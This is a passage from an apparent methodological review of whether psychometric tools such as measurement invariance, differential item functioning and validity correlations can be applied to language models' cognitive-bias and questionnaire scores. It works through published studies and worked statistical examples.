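Whole models are better respondents, since they differ without anyone telling them to. But they are far from independent. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, explain the cost with a formula from survey sampling, the design effect:

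design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is how strongly answers from the same cluster resemble one another. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. Suppose a researcher runs 20 models 50 times each and ρ is 0.9. The design effect is 45.1, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 22.

The same formula applies to families. The 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested came from 49 families, or about five per family. If ρ within a family were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 80 unrelated models. Even that estimate would be optimistic, because different families are trained on much of the same public text, and some models are trained on the output of others. Didenko and colleagues cite a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual statistical corrections. With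 11 to 20 models, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

It is also unclear what population the models are a sample of. A psychologist can define a population, such as English-speaking adults, and draw people from it, but the available models are whatever developers have released. A result for the models of 2026 may not hold for those of 2027.

### An invariance study for anchoring

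Such a study could start with a pool of general knowledge questions that people and models first answer without anchors. The researcher would keep 40 questions on which both groups are about equally uncertain, judging by how much the estimates vary between respondents and between paraphrases. Otherwise a difference in knowledge would show up as a difference in loadings. The questions would form four sets of ten, each mixing topics.

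Each question would have a high anchor, the true value multiplied by 1.5, and a low anchor, the true value divided by 1.5. People would see the anchor on the screen of a random-number generator, and models would receive it as the output of a random-number tool. Both would then say whether the quantity is higher or lower than the anchor and give an estimate. In each set, a respondent would get five high anchors and five low ones, assigned at random.

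To score a set, the researcher takes the logarithm of each estimate and subtracts the average for that question in that group. The set score is

(average after high anchors − average after low anchors) / ln(2.25),

because the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one. If a respondent's estimates average 0.12 above the norm after high anchors and 0.12 below it after low ones, the score is 0.24/0.81, or about 0.30. A respondent who always guesses high gains equally on both averages, so the habit cancels.

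The respondents could be 500 people from each of two countries and one model from each of about 50 families. That is too few models to estimate 40 loadings reliably, so the questions are grouped into sets. If anchoring questions correlate at 0.126 in people, scores on two sets of ten should correlate at about 0.59, enough for a clear factor. If they correlate at 0.01, as Weber and Röseler's best score implied, the sets would correlate at about 0.09 and there would be hardly any factor.

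The researcher would fit the one-factor model to all three groups, then require equal loadings, then equal intercepts.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The four sets share no factor in people | There is no human construct to carry over, and the study stops |
| They share a factor in people but not in models | Configural invariance fails |
| The loadings differ | Metric invariance fails, and equal susceptibility produces unequal shifts |
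| Only the intercepts differ | Scalar invariance fails, and the group averages are not comparable |
| The models hardly differ from one another | The loadings in models are unknown, and the result is neither a pass nor a failure |

The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference counts as a failure. One could convert each difference in loadings or intercepts into its effect on a group's average score, and set the limit at 0.05. A set of questions would then pass only if the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect above that limit. A statistically nonsignificant difference would not be enough to pass, because with 50 models even a serious difference could go undetected. If a set failed, the researcher could test each question to look for the ones responsible.

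### Human groups fail these tests too

One might object that this standard is too strict, since many comparisons between people don't meet it. Even the human samples in the two personality studies fell short of the usual fit standard, with indices of 0.79 and 0.75. Scalar invariance often fails between countries, and Didenko and colleagues describe a dispute among survey researchers over how strictly to require it. If psychologists still compare Germans with Brazilians, it seems unfair to require perfection before comparing people with models.

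The objection is right about perfect invariance. The proposed study includes two countries to test the more important question of whether people and models differ more than groups of people do. Existing results suggest that they do, at least on questionnaires. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared the factor structure of simulated survey answers with that of answers from 263 people. The similarity was 0.82 for the median text-generating model, against 0.97 for a group of 100 people. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) found that none of six models recovered the four styles of humour that a questionnaire measures, while subsamples of people closely resembled one another. But subsamples of one human sample are the easiest comparison. People who speak another language would be a fairer one, and the gap might then be smaller.

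Scalar invariance is also unnecessary for some comparisons. Didenko and colleagues measured cultural values in 20 models and found that the models kept much the same order across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, even where their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Ranking models can therefore be useful even when comparing their averages with people's would not be.

People and models could pass the test without sharing a mechanism. A model that sometimes copies the anchor can have the same average score as people who move every estimate partway toward it, so the two could pass a test of loadings and intercepts. They would fail under Meredith's full definition, because the model's answers are more scattered. But even that definition concerns only the distribution of scores, and a model could match the whole distribution by predicting what people would answer. Centaur was trained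 on human responses to experiments, which is the kind of training that would teach a model to do this.

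## Differential item functioning: finding the items that behave differently

When a test fails measurement invariance, a few of its items may be responsible. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when groups answer it differently even after researchers have matched them on what the test measures. Exam boards look for DIF to find unfair questions. For example, a maths problem with a long written introduction may be harder for students who are still learning the language than for others who are equally good at maths.

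A plain difference in scores is not DIF. *DIF Detection and Description* (1992), a report from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, calls a plain difference "impact". Suppose a scripted majority gives a wrong answer to a quiz question, and 60% of people but only 30% of model runs give that answer too. The researcher divides respondents into high and low conformers by their answers to the other questions. Among people and models alike, 70% of high conformers and 20% of low conformers follow the majority on this question. But 80% of the people are high conformers, compared with 20% of the model runs. The overall rates are then

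people: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

models: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

The item has no DIF despite its 30-point gap, because people and models at the same level of conformity answer it the same way.

### An odds ratio for matched respondents

Now suppose that, among people and model runs with the same conformity score, 60% of the people and 30% of the model runs give the biased answer. The odds of the biased answer are 60/40, or 1.5, for people and 30/70, or 0.43, for models. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5.

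In practice respondents have many different scores, and each level of the score has its own odds ratio. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, combined them with a formula that Mantel and Haenszel had developed for medical data:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N).

At each level, A is the number of people who give the biased answer and B the number who don't. C and D are the same counts for model runs, and N is the total. The sums run over all the levels. If 60 of 100 people and 30 of 100 runs give the biased answer at a single level, α is (60 × 70 / 200) / (40 × 30 / 200), or 3.5 again. An α of 1 means that matched people and models have the same odds of giving the biased answer.

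ETS converts α to another scale with the formula −2.35 × ln(α). Under the rules in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), DIF is negligible if the result is below 1 in absolute value or not significantly different from zero. It is large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. An odds ratio of 3.5 gives −2.94, which counts as large with 100 people and 100 independent runs. The minus sign here means that people, the reference group, give the biased answer more often, whereas on an exam it would mean that the item favours them.

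### When the gap depends on the score

The Mantel-Haenszel formula averages over levels, so it can miss an item whose gap changes direction from one level to another. For example, an item could have these rates of the biased answer, with 100 people and 100 model runs at each level.

| Score on the other items | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% |
| High | 60% | 40% |

The formula gives (6 + 18) / (16 + 8) = 1, even though the item separates high from low conformers among people and is unrelated to conformity in models.

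Logistic regression can detect this. It predicts the probability p of the biased answer from the matching score S, the group G (0 for people, 1 for models) and their interaction:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, called the logit. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ doesn't, the item has uniform DIF, so the odds ratio is the same at every score. For the item with the odds ratio of 3.5, β₂ is −1.25. If β₃ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform. If low and high scores in the table are coded as 0 and 1, β₁ is 1.79 and β₃ is −1.79. These add to zero for models, whose answers don't depend on the score.

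To test an item, researchers fit the equation with the score alone, then add the group, then the interaction, and check whether each addition improves the fit. Since tiny improvements become statistically significant in large samples, researchers usually also require the improvement to reach a minimum size.

### Six chatbots take a chemistry test

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied DIF to chatbots' answers on assessments, which to their knowledge no earlier study had done. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each chatbot took each test 20 times,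 in separate sessions.

Zeinfeld and colleagues matched people with chatbots on the rest score, which is the number of correct answers on every item except the one being tested. They also removed people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range, since those people had no chatbot to match. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 exam items, and logistic regression flagged 10 on each test.

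Mantel-Haenszel flagged all 20 items that logistic regression flagged, but in the opposite direction every time. Four of the chemistry items show this conflict.

| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Matched chatbots, by Mantel-Haenszel | Matched chatbots, by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Do better | Do worse |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Do worse | Do better |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Do worse | Do better |
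| 22 | 66% | 24% | Do better | Do worse |

Chemistry is the only test with published scores for each item. The logistic regression results agree with the direction of the raw difference on all 10 items that method flagged, but the Mantel-Haenszel results have the opposite direction on all 17 of theirs. A reversed sign in the Mantel-Haenszel results is a much better explanation than the effect of matching. Matching can reverse a raw difference, but it is unlikely to do so on 17 items when the groups' overall averages are as close as 71% for students and 76% for chatbots.

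This mistake is easy to make. *Differential Item Functioning*, a textbook chapter, notes that a common function in the statistical language R picks the group of interest by the alphabetical or numerical order of the labels. Zeinfeld and colleagues used a different function, so the cause of the conflict in their tables is unknown. They treat it as a real disagreement between the methods. They also stress that DIF can favour chatbots on items where students have the higher raw score, citing items 6 and 7. That is possible, but these two items are poor evidence for it if the sign is wrong.

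### What the placebo runs can show

To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Any item flagged in these placebo runs is a false alarm regardless of its direction, so a reversed sign doesn't affect the result.

Their counts don't support their conclusion that Mantel-Haenszel is too noisy to use alone. Across all items and runs, the method raised a false alarm in 2.5% of the chemistry checks and 3.4% of the exam checks, both below the 5% that the significance level allows. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* also found in simulations that the method produced false alarms at about the expected rate.

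Logistic regression raised no false alarms on the exam. On the chemistry test its false-alarm rate was about 3%, no better than Mantel-Haenszel's, and most of the false alarms came from items 5, 9 and 10, each flagged in 8 to 11 of the 50 runs. These items correlated very weakly with the rest score in the student data (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04). Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items whose correlation with the rest score is at least 0.2.

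The rule makes sense, because matching on the rest score achieves little if the item is almost unrelated to it. But the evidence for the 0.2 cut-off comes mainly from three items, and the false flags may instead be due to how easy the items were. The six chemistry items that logistic regression wrongly flagged more than once were also the six easiest, with over 90% of students answering correctly. Only a few people in a placebo group of 60 would get such an item wrong, so one or two extra mistakes could look like a substantial difference.

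The placebo runs also leave out the most serious risk of false alarms, which is that the chatbots' answers are not independent. The 120 answers to an item come from only six systems, whereas the placebo's 60 answers come from 60 different people. If GPT-4o misreads a diagram, it will probably do so in most of its 20 runs, and the analysis will count each one as a separate failure. A fairer placebo would pick six students and copy each one's answers 20 times, with a few random changes. The number of chatbot responses is also unclear. The method description gives 120 and the placebo runs use 60, but the published chemistry scores fit 96. One score is 0.990, which is 95/96 after rounding and can't be produced by rounding any fraction of 120 or 60.

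Two chemistry experts then examined the items flagged by logistic regression. Chatbots did better than matched students on items with a tempting misconception, such as the idea that table salt consists of atoms. They did worse on items with incomplete diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. The experts knew the direction of each difference beforehand and did not examine any unflagged items, so these features are hypotheses about why the items behaved differently. The misconception hypothesis is relevant to bias tests, which are also built around answers that tempt people. If chatbots avoid some tempting answers and not others, a total bias score will depend heavily on which ones the test includes.

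### The same models in different languages

DIF can also compare conditions that share the same respondents. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave two tests to about 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. One test has 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and the other has 400 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in seven languages. The groups are the language versions, and each item's English version is the baseline.

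For the DIF analysis they used the Rasch model, in which the logit of a correct answer is simply

ability − difficulty.

A model may do worse in Swahili because it knows less Swahili or because a particular question translates badly. Its total score doesn't separate these causes, and Dhar and colleagues note that matching on ability is ill-defined in this setting. They instead used anchor items (unrelated to anchoring bias), the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Requiring these items to have the same average difficulty in both languages puts the languages on one scale, so any other item can then be checked for a shift in difficulty.

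On average, 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the academic items showed significant DIF relative to English. The rate for academic items ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits for maths items and 1.50 for academic items (odds ratios of about 3.1 and 4.5).

A third to a half of the items changed in relative difficulty, even though the same models answered them and the questions were meant to be the same. Moving from people to models also changes the respondents, and often the presentation, so it would be surprising if every item kept its relative difficulty. However, the method can't detect a translation problem that affects every anchor item equally, because the problem would look like lower ability in that language.

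A difference on one item isn't DIF unless the analysis adjusts for an underlying trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English, and states that the differences are not DIF in the conventional sense because the analysis makes no such adjustment.

### When no answer is correct

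DIF analysis can be used on items that have no correct answer. *Extending the PROMIS item bank* applies it to a health questionnaire about taking part in social activities, checking whether people of different ages, sexes or education levels answer an item differently at the same level of participation. A researcher can also apply it to a conformity test by scoring whether the test-taker gives the majority's wrong answer.

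Framing is harder, because no single answer is biased. Someone who takes the sure option under gain wording may be responding to the frame or may simply be cautious. The analysis therefore has to include the cue. Let p be the probability of choosing the gamble, and let C be 0 for gain wording and 1 for loss wording. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG + C(β₄ + β₅S + β₆G + β₇SG).

The terms outside the brackets describe choices under gain wording, including any general difference between people and models in their preference for gambles (β₂). The terms inside describe how much the loss wording changes those choices. β₆ measures uniform DIF in the framing effect, and β₇ measures non-uniform DIF. Anchoring items produce estimates instead of choices, so for them the equation can predict the logarithm of the estimate, which is the scale Jhang used to compute each item's anchoring index.

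Whether an item has DIF can depend on the scale. Suppose the share of matched people choosing the gamble rises from 30% under gain wording to 60% under loss wording, and the share of models rises from 10% to 25%. In percentage points, the effect is twice as large in people (30 against 15). The odds ratios are nearly the same, at 3.5 for people and 3.0 for models. Logistic regression would therefore show little DIF, while an analysis of percentages would show a lot. Exams have the same problem in principle, but bias researchers usually report shifts in percentage points, so they need to decide in advance which scale defines equal susceptibility.

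### A matching score made of doubtful items

Researchers looking for a few bad items in an exam usually have good reason to trust the rest. When a bias test is given to models, the validity of every item is in question, and the matching score is computed from those same items.

DIF analysis that matches on total score can detect only items that differ from the rest of the test. If models copy the majority's answer on every conformity item, their total scores rise but no item shows DIF, and the researcher would conclude that the models are more conformist. If copying raises the logit by 1 on half the items and has no effect on the others, matching on the total makes the affected items look about 0.5 too high and the unaffected ones about 0.5 too low, so the unaffected items seem faulty too.

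The chemistry and exam results probably contain some of this. Logistic regression flagged ten items in the chatbots' favour and ten against them. We should expect a rough balance, because among respondents with equal totals, a group that does better on some items must do worse on others. A flag against the chatbots means only that they did worse on that item than their other answers suggest.

A common remedy is to remove the flagged items from the matching score and run the analysis again. Zwick (2012) reviews this step, known as criterion refinement, in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*. It works when most items are sound, but otherwise it may remove the sound ones. Choosing the matching items by computer is not an easy solution either, since the dissertation *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis* found one program for doing this less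 than effective.

Classic bias tests also have very few items. The disease problem is a single item, which leaves nothing to match on. Berthet's anchoring test has 12 questions. A short test gives an unreliable matching score, and an unreliable score doesn't really match the groups. If the score is equally reliable in both groups and its errors behave in the usual way, people and models with the same score still differ on average by

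(1 − reliability) × the true difference between the groups.

This is because an unusually high score for a model is partly luck, so the model's true level is probably closer to the average for models. Suppose people really are more susceptible than models by one standard deviation. With a reliability of 0.71, as in Teovanović's anchoring test, matched people and models still differ by 0.29 standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.15, the highest that Weber and Röseler obtained, they differ by 0.85, so matching has removed little of the difference. Sound items would then tend to show DIF in the same direction, only because people are more susceptible.

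Including the studied item in the matching score removes this error if the Rasch model holds. But Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, points out that this result doesn't hold for items in general. The result wouldn't apply, for example, if some anchoring questions revealed susceptibility much better than others.

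Zeinfeld and colleagues' cut-off would exclude many anchoring items before the analysis began. If 17 questions correlate with one another at 0.01, as Weber and Röseler's best score implies, each correlates with the total score on the other 16 at only about 0.04. If they correlate at 0.126, the average in the pooled human studies, that figure rises to about 0.30, which would pass.

### What to match on

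No single matching variable solves all these problems, but several are workable.

| Matching variable | What it makes equal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Score on many other items for the same bias | The tendency that those items share | Misses any fault common to all the items |
| Score on a few items that researchers chose in advance as the fairest | The same tendency, if they chose well | Low reliability |
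| Answers to the same questions without the cue | Knowledge and uncertainty | Doesn't measure susceptibility |
| A different kind of test of the same bias | Whatever that test measures | The other test must also work in both groups |

A long test is the best starting point for the same-bias score. If anchoring items correlate at 0.126, a 40-item test would have a reliability of about 0.85. The items should also balance the position and label of the biased answer, because Meyer and colleagues found that response bias can account for most of the differences between models' total scores.

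Answers without the biasing cue are easy to collect. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark covering anchoring and other biases, already includes every test with and without the cue, and each version has a computable answer. Its standard procedure uses a temperature of zero, which doesn't reveal how uncertain a model is.

Matching on these answers addresses the problem that a knowledgeable model may look resistant to anchors only because it is sure of the answer. But equally uncertain people and models may still differ in susceptibility. A remaining gap could therefore be a true difference between the groups rather than a fault in the item, and it would be wrong to call it DIF. It is better to use these answers as an additional variable alongside the score on other items.

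None of these variables works if the groups don't overlap on it. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes evidence that models' answers vary less than people's. If nearly every model followed the majority on none or one of 12 items while most people did so on three to eight, there would be few models and people with the same score to compare.

### A DIF study of conformity

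A few searches of the literature found no published study that applies DIF to anchoring, framing or conformity items across people and models, though a fuller search might find one. Some related work compares people and models item by item. In *Rating the Raters*, nine models judged comments on ten questions about hate speech. After adjustment for each model's overall severity, 30 of the 90 model-question pairs differed significantly from the human baseline. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* had a model answer 14 survey items as various personas. Relative to the other items, two about scanning for malware were 1.8 logits harder for the personas than for people, an odds ratio of about 6.

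Conformity is the easiest of the three biases to start with, because the majority's wrong answer is simple to count. A study could use 40 new quiz questions, 600 people and one model from each of 50 families. Each person would answer a random half of the questions alone, and the other half after five participants had all given the same wrong answer. Each model would answer every question both ways, in separate conversations. For each question, the matching score would be how much more often the respondent chose the majority's wrong answer on the other questions when the majority was present than when it was absent. The equation for framing would also work here, with C indicating whether the majority was present.

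A study of fifty models can find only large differences. If 60% of people and 30% of models followed the majority on a question, the 95% confidence interval around the odds ratio of 3.5 would run from about 1.8 to 6.7. The study would usually miss an odds ratio of 1.5. Testing 40 questions at a 5% significance level would also produce about two false positives, and the researcher would need a stricter level or a second sample to rule them out.

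Before looking at the models, the researcher could test the method on people alone. Replacing the models with 50 random participants would show how often the method raises false alarms. Changing those participants' answers to copy the majority on five questions would show whether the method flags those five. Repeating this with 30 altered questions would show how inaccurate the matching score becomes when most of the test is faulty.

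Asch's line task, rewritten as text, could be the 41st item. If matched models followed the majority less often than people on that item but about equally often on the new ones, the most likely reason would be that the models recognised the experiment. The researcher would need to ask the human participants whether they recognised it too.

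## Whether bias scores agree with one another and predict behaviour

Researchers can also learn what a bias score measures without human participants, by checking what else it correlates with across models. If a test measures susceptibility to anchoring, models that score high on it should also score high on other anchoring tests. A company choosing a model to estimate costs will care more about whether the score predicts how far the model's estimates shift toward an old figure in a document.

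### What a score should correlate with

A score has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same construct or closely related ones. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate with measures of unrelated things, and predictive validity if it predicts what the respondent does outside the test. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl combined such expectations into a "nomological network", the relations that a theory predicts between a construct, other constructs and observable behaviour.

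*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity with two later ones. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, and a test is valid to the extent that the observed correlations match the predicted ones. Denny Borsboom's causal account is stricter, because the construct must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account requires researchers to justify each interpretation or use of a score with evidence, whether or not the construct is real.

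Freiesleben prefers the network account for research on models' capabilities, with reasoning as the main example. The causal account would require researchers to find the construct inside the model, but so far they have mostly traced narrow behaviours such as addition. The inferential account does little to clarify what a word like "reasoning" means. Borsboom objects that networks in psychology are rarely rich enough to pin down a term, and that correlations, however large, are not sufficient. Freiesleben replies that researchers can give one set of models far more tests than they could give one set of people.

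That reply works better for reasoning than for anchoring. Researchers studying reasoning can start from a well-supported psychological theory of how it relates to memory and other abilities. People's anchoring scores are so unreliable that they hardly correlate even with each other, so there is little of a human network to start from. The inferential account also seems to be enough for the predictive claim, since a company can use a score that forecasts budget errors without knowing what the score measures. The same-construct claim requires the network, and the same-mechanism claim requires causal evidence.

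Suppose a researcher gives 60 unrelated models an anchoring test made of general knowledge questions, along with some other tests. Correlations with anchoring tests that use other kinds of questions would support the score as a measure of anchoring, while correlations mainly with tests of general knowledge would undermine it.

| Correlation of the anchoring score with | Supports the score | Sinks the score |
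|---|---|---|
| The same test with new questions | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| An anchoring test that uses cost estimates instead of facts | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions without anchors | −0.15 | −0.80 |
| The pull of an outdated figure in a real budget task | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The test is equally reliable in both columns, so a reader could not distinguish them by Cronbach's alpha. In the right-hand column, the score mostly measures how much a model knows.

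Most benchmarks for language models lack these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% had some evidence of construct validity. Only 35.2% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 31.2% included one with a more realistic setting.

### Two large batteries of bias tests

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases that often come up in publications about management. For each bias they wrote a pair of templates, one with the biasing cue and one without. In the anchoring pair, a manager decides what percentage of a resource to allocate, and the cue is an earlier question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. They used GPT-4o to fill in the templates for 200 management scenarios,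 making five tests of each bias per scenario, or 30,000 in total. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

For most tests, the score is

score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions and k is +1 or −1, which keeps the direction consistent. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores are in the human direction. Dividing by the larger answer has an awkward effect. On a seven-point scale, a move between 1 and 2 counts as 0.5 and a move between 6 and 7 as only 0.14, so a model that habitually gives low answers can look more biased than one that gives high answers.

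Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models. The average score was about 0.4 for both framing and anchoring, and about 0.3 for the bandwagon effect, which is related to conformity. Models differed widely. Mistral Small scored 0.01 on the bandwagon effect, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.80.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested fewer biases on more models. The researchers collected over 2.8 million responses on eight biases from 45 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average share of biased answers across the eight biases ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. All the responses come from just 220 scenarios, 20 to 40 per bias, so the evidence is narrower than the number of responses suggests. The researchers filled each scenario with 25 sets of details, wrote every result at five levels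 of detail, and ran 20 of the models at several temperatures.

The measures also differed. Malberg and colleagues scored the difference between a model's answers to two versions of a question, whereas Knipper and colleagues counted how often a model gave the answer they had classed as biased. Knipper and colleagues' example of framing is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better because 89% of the patients survive, so a model that does the subtraction will answer correctly. As with Kim and colleagues' leading questions, a correct answer doesn't rule out a framing effect in the disease problem.

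### Do different tests rank models alike?

Nine models appear in both batteries: Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5-72B, four Llama models, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Neither team compared its ranking with the other's, but the published averages are enough to calculate the rank correlations.

| Scores compared across the nine models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Anchoring in one battery, anchoring in the other | 0.10 |
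| Framing in one battery, framing in the other | −0.11 |
| Anchoring and framing, both from Malberg and colleagues | 0.27 |
| Anchoring and framing, both from Knipper and colleagues | 0.49 |

Qwen2.5-72B was the most resistant of the nine models to anchoring in Knipper and colleagues' results and the second most anchored in Malberg and colleagues'. Scores for two different biases from the same battery agreed better than scores for the same bias from different batteries. Psychologists take this pattern as a sign that a test's format and scoring affect the results more than the trait it is meant to measure.

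Nine models are too few to establish the pattern, though. An observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.7. Low reliability would also pull the correlations toward zero. Llama 3.2 1B's scores are doubtful because it failed to choose an option in a third of Malberg and colleagues' tests, but the first two correlations are still only 0.14 and 0.10 without it.

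In a larger sample, the 45 models tested by Knipper and colleagues, resistance to anchoring and resistance to framing correlate at 0.58. General ability is a simpler explanation for this than a general proneness to bias. The researchers found that resistance rose with model size up to about 32 billion parameters, and a more able model should do better on any question that has a best answer.

A third set of anchoring scores, from Huang and colleagues, agrees no better. It ranks the four models it shares with Malberg and colleagues' battery in exactly the reverse order, with Llama 3.2 1B the most anchored and GPT-4o the least. An exact reversal of four models would happen by chance one time in 24. The scoring may be responsible, since Huang and colleagues counted shifts away from the anchor as well as toward it. Even so, someone who used one of these tests to choose the least anchored of the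 four would pick the model that is most anchored on the other.

### Status quo bias: opposite results

Status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, is a harder case than anchoring because studies disagree even about its direction in models. Malberg and colleagues found that the models they tested strongly preferred change on average. Jhang contrasts this result with experiments by Horton (2023), in which models preferred the current state.

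The models and the prompts both differed, so either could explain the conflict. A manager asked to make a decision may take the question as a hint that something needs changing, while a prompt describing an existing policy may imply that somebody had good reasons for it. Jhang points out that earlier prompts often mixed three things: a label marking one option as the current state, a default already filled in, and a suggestion that somebody recommends that option.

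In late 2026 Jhang separated them in 32 everyday decisions. Models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated the probability that one of two options was better for the person in the story. The prompt said that the label or the default had been assigned at random and that switching cost nothing. In another condition, an adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances recommended one of the options. The effect of each cue is

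effect = estimate for an option when it has the cue − estimate for it when the other option has the cue.

None of the planned tests confirmed an effect of the label or the default, but the advice had a large effect. This fits the idea that earlier prompts influenced models by implying a recommendation. The evidence is not conclusive, because Jhang asked which option was better for someone else rather than which one the model would choose. Jhang also notes that these results do not show that the label and the default have no effect.

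The nomological network makes the conflict more puzzling. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is a common explanation of status quo bias in people, because giving up what one has feels like a loss. Yet in Malberg and colleagues' results, the models were loss-averse on average (about 0.3) and still preferred change. Freiesleben writes that when data contradict a network, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong for these respondents, or both, and recommends doubting the test first, since researchers have only begun to validate tests for models. That seems right here. Running both teams' original prompts on the same current models would cost very little and would show whether the prompts explain the disagreement.

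### Is a bias profile a stable property of a model?

Bias scores that disagree between batteries may still measure something consistent within a single battery. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether a model's profile of scores depends more on its pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or on its later instruction tuning. They trained two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, repeating every combination three times with different random seeds. They then tested each resulting model for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' battery.

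The profiles grouped more by base model than by instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models resemble their own group much more than the other. The score was 0.104 for groups based on base model, 0.028 for groups based on instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern.

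A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a good deal and pretraining does not fully determine the bias profile. Tuning also had large effects on individual biases. Both base models scored near zero before tuning on a test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid. After tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. Most of the retuned models scored in the direction typical of their base model, whichever data they had trained on, so pretraining seems to influence which biases tuning brings out.

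"Pretraining" here includes every difference between the two base models, which differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. The main experiment used a form of tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights, which may have left more of the base model's behaviour intact than full tuning would. All four base models are far older and smaller than those in use at the end of 2026, which go through much more training after the first stage.

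The part of the profile that survives retraining could also be a response bias, such as a tendency to choose high numbers. Itzhak and colleagues would need other measures of the same biases to rule this out.

### Questionnaire scores and later behaviour

The clearest attempts to predict behaviour come from questionnaires. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, established scales of sexism, racism and moral values. The scales correlated with one another in the directions expected from theory and human research. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (0.47), and those that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Both correlations are below the level of about 0.49 that a sample of 17 models needs to be clearly different from zero,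 so they are only modest evidence of convergent validity. Shared habits in answering agree–disagree questions could also contribute to these correlations.

The researchers then gave the models ordinary tasks. To test for sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women and counted words tied to gender stereotypes. To test for racism, they asked for housing recommendations for white and Black users who were otherwise identical, and compared how wealthy the suggested neighbourhoods were. To test moral values, they asked for advice on realistic dilemmas. If the scales predicted behaviour, models with higher scores would have shown more of the matching behaviour, but the correlations were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored as less biased tended to behave in a more biased way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score,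 yet its letters for women used many words about warmth.

Unreliable scores alone cannot explain the negative correlation, because noise pushes a correlation toward zero. Some of the scores were very unreliable, though: Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. The behavioural measure may also be inadequate, since each scale had only one matching task, and warm words in a letter may have little to do with the hostility that part of the sexism scale measures.

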